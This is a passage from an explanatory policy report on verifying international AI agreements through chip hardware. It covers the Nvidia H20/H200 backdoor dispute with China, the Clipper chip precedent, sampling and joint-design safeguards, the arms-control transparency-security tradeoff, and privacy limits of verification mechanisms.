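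These doubts became a public dispute in the summer of 2025. In May, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported plans for what became the Chip Security Act. In July the Trump administration lifted its ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The administration's AI Action Plan, released the same month, proposed using location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

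Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that on 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might have built backdoors into some chips, which would let them switch on microphones or collect data by sending certain signals. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks of the H20 and submit supporting documents. The regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025).

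The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and it said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. It did not name the experts or identify a flaw in the H20. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but it can lead to a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, about seven weeks after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products.

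The claim about tracking was plausible. Researchers had already demonstrated a location check on the H100. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) also relayed an interview in which Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed this account. The ability to add tracking does not show that Nvidia hid it in the H20, and Foster's account does not concern remote shutdown.

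Nvidia denied the allegation on the evening of the summons. It went further on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. The company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that a remote control built into hardware is a single point of failure, because anyone who learns to operate it gains the same power as the official user. Phone owners choose to turn on features that find or wipe a lost phone, whereas Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

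This is a strong argument against kill switches but a weaker one against a location check that only requires a chip to answer a message. As evidence about the H20, it is a claim by a company that wanted to sell the chip in China and avoid new requirements at home.

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced software, later named Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate which country a chip is in. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), it is "read only", meaning that Nvidia's servers cannot write data back to the chip. Customers decide whether to install it. Nvidia is releasing the program that runs on customers' machines as open source so that they can audit it, but they cannot audit the chip or its firmware.

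Nvidia first promoted the software as a way to find overheating and failing parts. A year later its co-founder, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed it to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Both descriptions can be true, but a suspicious buyer will notice that a maintenance tool now helps enforce export controls.

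### Security or industrial policy?

Beijing soon followed its questions with notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported in August 2025. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work.

The argument then moved to the H200, a more capable chip that the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms by May 2026, but that Beijing had set its own limits. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy some H200s for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference,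 which means running finished models.

The first H200 deliveries to China came in August under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China. Its licensed Hopper sales there were $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The announcement alone does not show that Beijing ended the trade.

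The August 2025 guidance fits a security motive, since a spy would gain most from government and military computers. The later rules look more like industrial policy. Chinese chips cannot yet match some of the H200's capabilities, which are especially useful for training, and officials let some H200s in for training while steering inference towards domestic suppliers. If officials had been convinced that the H200 contained a working backdoor, they probably would not have risked using it to train the country's leading models. But the same division also makes sense as protection against a shutdown, which would delay a training run but would stop an AI service already in use.

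The timing of the summons suggests that Beijing may also have wanted something to bargain with. Chen (2025) noted in *For Nvidia* that it came days after trade talks with the United States in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington approved H20 exports.

Chinese buyers have often been less cautious than their government. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US rules. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reported that a university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported a similar case at a state-owned company. Evidently some buyers close to the state wanted computing power more than they feared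 a backdoor. The university may also have kept its chips off the internet, which would have blocked any remote signal.

Security was probably a real concern for Beijing in 2025, but protecting Chinese chipmakers explains more of what it did in 2026. The two motives are hard to separate because both are reasons to depend less on American technology. A more trustworthy design could remove the security objection, but it would not make China want to keep buying from Nvidia. A government can also allege a backdoor without believing in one, and each American proposal to track chips makes the accusation easier to believe.

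### The Clipper chip

Nvidia and other opponents of built-in controls often point to the Clipper chip, a US attempt to build government access into commercial hardware. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, developed it in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. With each call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the key to that call, encrypted with another key unique to the chip. Two federal agencies each held half of the chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen.

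In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in how the Clipper chip checked the field that gave investigators access to encrypted conversations. The receiving chip used a code of only 16 bits, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could generate fields until one was accepted and then hold a conversation that investigators could not decrypt. The attack blocked government access, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group critical of the Chip Security Act, describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor.

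Only one commercial phone included the chip, and political support for it disappeared. Buyers had little reason to choose it because the NSA kept the encryption algorithm secret, so outsiders could not examine it freely, and other products offered encryption without government access.

Like Clipper, a location check is a feature that a government wants and the owner usually does not. The manufacturer would also sell the same chips to American and allied customers, so a flaw could affect them as well as smugglers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers might learn the location of chips in sensitive government and military systems. The decoys that could fool a location check closely resemble Blaze's attack.

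The comparison is much weaker on what the feature reveals. Clipper gave officials the content of private conversations, while a timing check reveals a chip's identity and roughly how far away it could be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch and does not expose the data on the chip. The servers that run the check need only the chips' public keys, which cannot decrypt anything. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* also cites experts who told Reuters that location verification need not weaken a chip's security.

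The market for Clipper was also different because its potential customers had alternatives. Chinese demand for the H200 was so strong by the end of October 2026 that sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server, about three times the price a year earlier. That demand could fade as Chinese chips improve.

Clipper is a much better guide to the risks of remote disablement. The Senate version of the Chip Security Act would have officials study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that this will lead to kill switches. A kill switch would give someone other than the owner real control over the chip, and Nvidia's argument about a single point of failure would fully apply.

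### Open and joint designs

Publishing the design of the verification device is the remedy closest to practical use. Aarne and Petrie point to three open-source projects that device makers could build on. OpenTitan and Caliptra are designs for the part of a chip that checks its firmware at start-up. seL4 is the core of an operating system, and its code has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. None of the three covers a whole AI chip. The projects also have limited resources, though governments could easily provide more.

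Experts can still miss a subtle weakness in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA planted weaknesses in two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The public specification for DES, from the 1970s, contained tables of numbers that its designers did not explain. Researchers later found that the tables protected it against an attack that was not publicly known at the time, although its short key was a real weakness. The suspicions about Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, are better supported. Its public specification also contained unexplained constants, and two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose them could have kept a secret that would let them predict the method's output. The US standards agency dropped it in 2014.

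Joint design, which is still only a proposal, is meant to fill this gap. Rival states would develop a device together, and each would have to justify its choices against the alternatives. If a state could not give a good reason for a number or a circuit, the others could refuse it. Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the tamper-proof enclosure of a flexHEG device. Engineers can check software and a chip's logic mathematically, but they have no comparable method for physical defences.

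The parties could also rely on an external monitor that both have inspected, such as a network tap. A small tap is easier to examine than an AI chip. The tap makes the reports more believable, but it does not remove a backdoor in the chip.

### Duplicate processors

If rivals cannot agree on a common design, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. One bloc's processor could send a false report only if the other bloc's processor produced the same one. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

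Duplication does not prevent a shutdown and could make one easier. Because any mismatch locks the device, a bloc could hide a trigger in its own processor that made it give a wrong answer, stopping every device that contains it. Importers would still be exposed to the leverage they feared from an off switch, and two blocs could hold that leverage instead of one.

The component that compares the outputs also needs protection that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They expect duplication to be affordable if security is a small part of the device's cost, for example if duplication raises security's share from 5% to 10%. Nobody has built such a device, and Aarne and Petrie leave its technical details for later work.

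Under a related proposal, each bloc would make the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then have good reason to make an enclosure that its rival could not open. Aarne and Petrie reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in the processor could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

### Supervised production and sampling

A trustworthy design is useful only if the factory follows it. Under the supervision Aarne and Petrie propose, factory machines would make only the approved guarantee processor unless an international representative authorised a change. Staff from each major bloc would watch production on site. Finished processors would travel in tamper-evident packaging to randomly chosen testing centres independent of the manufacturer. Customers would receive a random mix of devices, so an attacker who had corrupted one batch could not direct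 it to a chosen target. Chipmakers already test their products for manufacturing faults, but this international system does not exist.

Inspectors would also take a small random sample of finished devices for much more thorough tests. They would feed them unusual inputs, try to break into them, and take detailed images of some of the chips to compare with the design. Suppose that an attacker slips *n* compromised devices into production and inspectors sample a share *p* of all devices. Each compromised device has a chance of 1 − *p* of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that inspectors pick at least one is

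P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Aarne and Petrie describe this expression as the chance that inspectors pick no compromised devices, but their worked example correctly uses it as the chance that they pick at least one. If inspectors sample 1 device in 1,000 and the attacker has compromised 1,000, that chance is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

This is the chance of catching the attacker only if the tests detect every compromised device they examine. If they detect a share *d* of those devices, *p* in the formula becomes *pd*. The table shows the effect of missing half.

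| Compromised devices | Chance of detection with a perfect test | Chance with a test that misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 92% |

Sampling therefore works best against large-scale cheating. An attacker who wanted to shut down a country's AI computing, or train a large model in secret, would have to compromise thousands of devices and would probably be caught. Someone who wanted to steal a single powerful model might need to compromise only one. To have a 95% chance of finding that one device, inspectors would have to test 95% of production.

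If the backdoor is in the approved design, every sampled device contains it, so a larger sample does not help. Detection then depends on whether inspectors can recognise the backdoor, a problem that open and joint designs are meant to solve.

States cannot apply any of these production checks to the H20s and H200s already in China. Their owners can disconnect the chips from outside networks, which would block remote commands but also prevent the chips from responding to location checks.

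## State secrets: when proof of compliance helps a rival

A chip with no backdoor would still send accurate information to a rival government, and some of it could help that government win a war or catch up in AI. Political scientists call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It can prevent an agreement even when both governments want one and intend to comply.

### Too little transparency or too much

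In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both would save money, because inspections also reveal military secrets. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A government could remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access, but Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse because someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

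Their model has two states, which act in a series of rounds. The prover could secretly build a new weapon, and the verifier could respond with an attack or an arms build-up of its own. The prover will comply only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a cheating prover in a given round.
- λ is the chance that one round of cheating produces the weapon, which the verifier then sees at once.
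- S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding conflict. The verifier can offer up to this much as a reward for compliance.
- G is how much better off the prover would be with the weapon than if the verifier caught and punished it first.
- k is the cost of one round of cheating.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round compared with the present one.

Suppose S is 3, G is 6, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. If a round of cheating has a 20% chance of success, monitoring must have at least a 20% chance of exposing it. If cheating has a 40% chance of success, monitoring needs a 60% chance. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore requires much closer inspection.

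The formula gives the least monitoring that will deter cheating, τ<sub>min</sub>. There is also a maximum, τ<sub>max</sub>, because closer monitoring tells the verifier more about the prover's defences. Above this level, the verifier would gain more by using what it has learned to attack or outbuild the prover than by keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

τ<sub>min</sub> ≤ τ<sub>max</sub>

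If deterrence requires a 60% chance of detecting cheating, but inspections that give more than a 50% chance would reveal too much for the prover to be safe, no inspection system will satisfy both sides. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both states can arm and inspect each other, as they would under an AI treaty. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the prover could admit more inspectors until the verifier was satisfied.

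The historical cases that test the model account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. One is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Iraqi office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate one without learning about the other. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

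Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies could check compliance. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on medium-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It and the Soviet Union agreed on a more limited system in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. American negotiators had devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving the site was banned, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Much of the engineering for AI verification also aims to show compliance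 without revealing secrets.

Other writers think that monitoring is a secondary obstacle. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) goes further, arguing that meaningful arms control between the United States and China or Russia is impossible because those two countries want to overturn the existing order. That is too strong, since the Soviet Union also opposed the American-led order and still signed the INF Treaty. But the treaty also gives these writers some support. Soviet leaders dropped their objection to inspections largely because they decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than vital secrets, and better sensors would have achieved little without that change of mind.

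### What a rival could learn from AI verification

The facts that a verifier would most like to have about AI computing are also useful to a military planner.

| Fact reported | Use to the verifier | Use to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Limits how much training is possible | Shows how quickly the country could expand military AI |
| Location of chips | Lets inspectors find and recount them | Gives targets for missiles, sabotage and cyberattacks |
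| Electricity use | Can expose an undeclared data centre | Reveals weak points in the power grid |
| Workloads | Show whether a computation breaks the rules | Reveal research methods and what the military uses AI for |

A low chip count can be as sensitive as a high one. Inspections could expose a government that has exaggerated its AI strength, just as they would have exposed a weakness in Britain between the wars that rivals could only guess at. Location is the most sensitive fact for armed forces. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that a military that depends on AI chips will not want a verifier to know where all of them are. They also consider algorithms potentially very sensitive, since a rival that learned a better training method could copy it without buying more chips.

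Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are safer when the sites belong to private firms with no role in national security. Most large AI data centres are commercial, which should help, although companies have secrets of their own. But the line between commercial and military AI is already blurred. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points to US military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. It also cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. A government that sees a rival's companies this way will probably want to protect its own companies.

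*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the civilian uses of a technology affect arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies two of its ideas to AI. Inspectors need to see more when they cannot easily distinguish military from civilian use, and they learn more secrets in the process when the technology is built into much of the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions hold for AI, so *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

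It makes an exception for controls on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which it argues could work even with an imperfect tradeoff. Based on Coe and Vaynman's model, one reason may be that a state that feared losing control of such a system would gain less by building it in secret, so G would be smaller. In the example above with a 40% chance of success, lowering G from 6 to 5 reduces the necessary chance of detection from 60% to 38%.

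### Proving that no secret site exists

A state can show what happens at a declared data centre by opening it to inspection, but it cannot as easily show that it has no other data centres. Iraq faced this difficulty with weapons inspections, because each building that inspectors found empty did not rule out weapons elsewhere.

Harack and colleagues suggest working from the total supply of chips, because the more chips a verifier can account for, the fewer remain for a secret project. But a verifier who had accounted for 99% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would still be missing about 200,000, and in 2025 the largest models took tens of thousands to train. If a state made chips in a secret factory, the total would also be too low.

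Research is much easier to hide than large-scale training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project to build a frontier model would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

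Most of the tools for finding secret sites do not depend on hardware in the chips:

- Whistleblowers could receive rewards, and asylum for themselves and their families. Scher's model is a US financial regulator's programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Intelligence agencies could look for secret hiring, chip rentals and construction. Satellites can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not what it computes.
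- Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever used it.

Each of these carries its own security risk. A state that makes an accusation based on intelligence may expose the spy or the intercepted message behind it. An inspector could request a visit to a site that has nothing to do with AI. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches first.

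Electricity records could expose an undeclared data centre, but few governments would give a rival a map of their power grid. Harack and colleagues consider comparing the prover's records with the verifier's own estimates inside a secure computer that reveals only whether they match. Even this could leak secrets, because a verifier could adjust its estimates to learn where the biggest power users are, and the prover could infer from the results how much the verifier's spies already knew. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, so it does not always make agreement easier.

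### The START treaties

Nuclear arms control shows that hostile states sometimes accept intrusive inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991 to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. Its verification protocol runs to 500 pages. Much of the detail in such protocols exists to control what inspectors learn. For example, the country being inspected can cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors can count them without seeing their design.

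The first treaty is weaker evidence than its 2010 successor, New START, because the Soviet Union collapsed before the first treaty's inspections began. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors continued their visits after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, until the pandemic stopped them in 2020. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, also concludes that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

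The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin complained that the West was helping Ukraine to attack the air bases that American inspectors wanted to visit. Whatever his other motives, his complaint is an example of the security problem in Coe and Vaynman's model. The war had made the information more dangerous to give away, even though the inspections had not become more intrusive.

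Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with preparation, verifying AI agreements could become about as hard as the nuclear verification problems that states have already solved. Engineers would need secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and governments would need to start with an incomplete system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

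An inspector who walks through a general-purpose data centre sees the building, the machines and the cables, which are mostly what the inspector came to see. Harack and colleagues therefore expect hardware inspections to reveal fewer secrets than visits to missile sites did, provided that governments keep AI data centres away from weapons and weapons factories. Some checks would be harder than they are for missiles, because there are millions of chips. Inspectors could check each site thoroughly once but would then have to rely on samples and monitoring.

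Checking what the chips do is harder. A banned type of missile is a violation wherever it is, but the same chip can run a hospital's software and later plan air strikes. A treaty that only limits the number of chips could resemble START. Verifying one that regulates training or use would require examining computations, which contain most of the secrets.

### The Oxford Martin study's ratings

Harack and colleagues published their study in July 2025. To avoid relying on favourable conditions, they make four pessimistic assumptions:

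1. Developers can spread the training of a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors cannot ignore small sites.
2. Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
3. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
4. Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

They then rate examples from five families of agreement. The second column of ratings assumes five years of serious effort.

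| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
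| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that shares chips or knowledge must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. The agreements that states could verify today resemble earlier ones on civilian nuclear energy or joint institutions. For hardware-based verification, the most important change in the ratings is from "no" to "yes" for data centres. Harack and colleagues think that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that broader coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Ansari's estimate of five and a half to eight years is much longer because it concerns new mechanisms inside chips, which this plan avoids.

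The ratings are informed judgments, and the study's 27 authors do not all endorse every claim in it. The "yes" also depends on a type of secure facility that nobody has built and that the study says may not be feasible.

In the study, AI-enabled weapons remain difficult to verify even after five years. Inspectors can watch a data centre continuously, but a drone moves around, and its owner can load new software after an inspection. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. Under one proposal, weapons would log their actions, and their owner would prove later, perhaps years after a war, that the weapons had followed the rules. The owner would send rivals a hash of each log at the time, so it could not rewrite the log afterwards. But rivals may not trust a check that comes so late, and anyone who reads the logs will learn how the military operates.

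### Single-purpose devices and a neutral data centre

For data centres, the study proposes combining small verification devices with a shared facility for examining secret data. The devices would sit on the network between machines, like the tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed. Because they would do only one job and would not need the most advanced chips, the two sides could make them together in an older factory, or take samples apart to look for backdoors. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install such devices in as little as several months, though the cost of doing so at scale is unknown.

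The shared facility would be a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, that both sides had inspected and continued to monitor. As with Cankaya and colleagues' tap, the verifier would hold only hashes, and the prover would send the matching originals to the centre. Computers there would run the verifier's secret tests on the data, give both sides the results and then delete the data.

The prover's confidential computing hardware, rather than the network devices, could produce the hashes. If both produced them, a cheater would have to defeat two independent systems.

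The devices would hide the content of the work but not necessarily its timing. A rival could infer from a sudden rise in the number of hashes that a large project, or a military operation, had begun. Sending the hashes at a constant rate, or in daily or weekly batches, would conceal much of the timing, though batches would also delay the discovery of a violation.

The test results also leak information. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 20 well-chosen ones can distinguish between 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possibilities. A verifier could ask whether a model was larger than a certain size, then narrow the range with each test until it knew the size almost exactly. The prover would therefore want to read the tests before they ran, but the verifier would want to keep them secret so that the prover could not prepare a model to pass. Harack and colleagues suggest using openly published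 tests to check what the secret ones measure, but they leave open whether this can work.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third-party monitor might avoid the tradeoff, because it could report on compliance and keep everything else secret. But both sides would have to trust the monitor, and the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations body that carried out inspections in Iraq. A neutral data centre would face the same danger on a larger scale, because it would hold several powers' AI secrets in one building. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the world's most capable hackers.

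Some protections would create new problems. Cutting the centre off from outside networks would make it harder to hack, but also harder for the two sides to monitor. Each side might insist on the power to erase the computers' memory if someone attacked the building, which would also let either side halt verification. The host country could seize the site, but building several centres in different countries would at least prevent any one host from threatening to stop all checks.

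Automated tests may give unclear results, and a human expert might then have to look at the data. Because experts can't be made to forget what they see, the study considers banning them from working for any government or major AI company for several years or, in extreme cases, having them live in isolation for years. It says the strictest version would probably be unworkable in most situations.

### Hiding military computers from the verifier

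The neutral data centre protects what a military computes but does not hide where its computers are. To hide their location, Harack and colleagues suggest building small data centres inside shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container at a shared facility and seal it. The military could then move it anywhere, and the container's monitoring devices would keep reporting through a network that concealed their position. If a container stopped reporting, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection.

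The study calls the idea highly speculative and describes a way to defeat it. A verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and note exactly when the sensors in each container registered it. Repeating this a few times from different places would reveal every container's location. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder, but less precise sensors would also be worse at detecting tampering. Repairs are also a problem, because a container with broken chips must either keep running without them or return for a new inspection.

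A treaty could also allow containers to run finished models but not to train new ones. Training would then stay at large, known sites, where inspectors could watch it and a rival could attack it if the treaty collapsed. The hidden containers would probably survive such an attack, which would give the rival less reason to strike first.

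## Privacy: what deployers and their users would reveal

Companies would own most of the chips in a verification scheme, and much of the data on those chips would come from customers and private individuals. These groups have their own reasons to object, even where no military secrets are involved.

### Four privacy interests

"Privacy" covers at least four different interests here:

- Model weights and trade secrets. AI developers want to stop rivals from copying a model or learning how they trained it. O'Gara and colleagues, whose paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, warn that leaks could also intensify an AI race. Developers would copy each other's breakthroughs, or hurry to stay ahead of the next leak.
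- Customers' data. A hospital or bank that rents chips may put patient records or source code on them. It wants to hide these from the cloud company as well as from the verifier.
- Users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, work and politics, and few of them expect an inspector to read it.
- Freedom from state surveillance. Citizens may not want their government to know who uses AI and how much, even if officials never read a message.

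A safeguard that protects a company's secrets can still leave its users' privacy exposed. If a verification device hides a chatbot's model and messages from the verifier, the company running the chatbot may still be able to read what its users type. Usage records that contain no trade secrets could still reveal to a government which opposition group had started using AI.

### What each mechanism reveals

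The table shows what a verifier would learn from each mechanism if it worked as designed. The last row describes software that some proposals would add to the hardware to read users' prompts and the model's answers.

| Mechanism | Location | Chip-hours | Workload type | Model identity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Roughly, often only the country | No | No | No | No |
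| On-chip metering | No | Yes | Sometimes, if it counts several kinds of activity | No | No |
| External power monitor | Site already known | Estimate | A guess | No | No |
| Network tap that sends hashes | Site already known | No | Hints from the amount and timing of traffic | Only if the model crosses the tap and the verifier knows its hash | Hashes only; a secured facility checks samples |
| Remote attestation | No | No | Which software started | Yes, if the report includes the model's hash | No |
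| Test under confidential computing | No | No | The agreed test | Yes, by its hash | The result of the test |
| FlexHEG | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional; can be a single yes or no |
| Classifiers on prompts and outputs | No | No | Yes | Usually | Software reads all of it; people may see flagged cases |

Even with a "no" under content, the verifier may still be able to infer something about it. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in those tests were not trying to disguise their work.

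Traffic patterns can also expose individuals. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) warns that someone who knows when a person sent a request could match it to activity on a machine and identify the user. TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the isolated areas of a chip where confidential computing takes place. Gloria Z wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and it does not necessarily reflect the institute's views.

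According to the same analysis, researchers have extracted secrets from protected computations by reading a processor's performance counters. Similar counters are the cheapest basis for an on-chip meter. A meter that reported every second would give the verifier better evidence than one that reported a monthly total, but it would also leak more about the computation.

### Which guarantees hardware can provide

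Before accepting any of these mechanisms, a deployer would probably want to hand over no more data than the rule requires (data minimisation) and to have a guarantee that the verifier will use the data only to check that rule. It would probably also want to inspect the measurement code and to have legal protection against a later government extending the scheme.

Hardware helps most with data minimisation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical companion to the main flexHEG paper, describes options that differ in how much the deployer reveals. At one end, the deployer gives auditors detailed logs and copies of what was in the chips' memory. A milder version keeps the logs on site unless there is an incident. Another gives regulators access only after a delay, when the secrets in the logs are less valuable. At the other end, a device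 checks the work automatically and only the result leaves the building. An AI model could do the checking on the deployer's premises, where the deployer could make sure it sent nothing else out.

David Dalrymple, who developed the idea of flexHEG, originally wanted devices that enforced agreed rules entirely by themselves. No authority would receive any information from them, or even need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this is probably not feasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot observe its user's intentions, and looking for security flaws to fix involves much the same computation as looking for flaws to exploit. Many safety properties still have no definition precise enough for a chip to check them. Early devices would also need occasional physical inspections, so someone would have to keep a register of owners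 and locations.

Petrie and colleagues concede that owners will have to share some information with authorities. In their revised design, the device usually lets the owner choose whether to send it. A government might still force the owner to send it, so the design would do little to reassure a deployer under a legal order.

Limits on how disclosed data may be used depend almost entirely on law. A chip can restrict what data leaves it, but it can't stop a regulator that already has a company's usage figures from passing them to the police or the tax office. O'Gara and colleagues recommend rules on who may see what and under which circumstances, with judicial review and public reporting. They also want the owner to know about and consent to every disclosure.

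Remote attestation can help a deployer check that the program running is the one whose code was published. The hardware reports the hash of the program that started, and the deployer compares it with the hash of the program built from the published code. This works only if anyone can build exactly the same program from the same source code, which Gloria Z notes is not yet normal practice. Chipmakers may also fear that publishing the code would expose their designs, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing only the part that does the verification.

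Some checks would lose much of their value if their code were public. Petrie and Aarne point out that someone trying to cheat could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until a classifier they knew accepted it. Secrecy would prevent this, but then deployers could not inspect the classifier. A simple count of operations avoids this problem, because knowing how the count works does not help anyone lower it.

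Hardware offers only weak protection against later expansion. Devices could reject new rules unless several states had signed them, and Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for new software than for a small change to a setting. But an update could change who has to approve the next one. Owners could refuse updates if the design allowed it, but a law could require them to accept.

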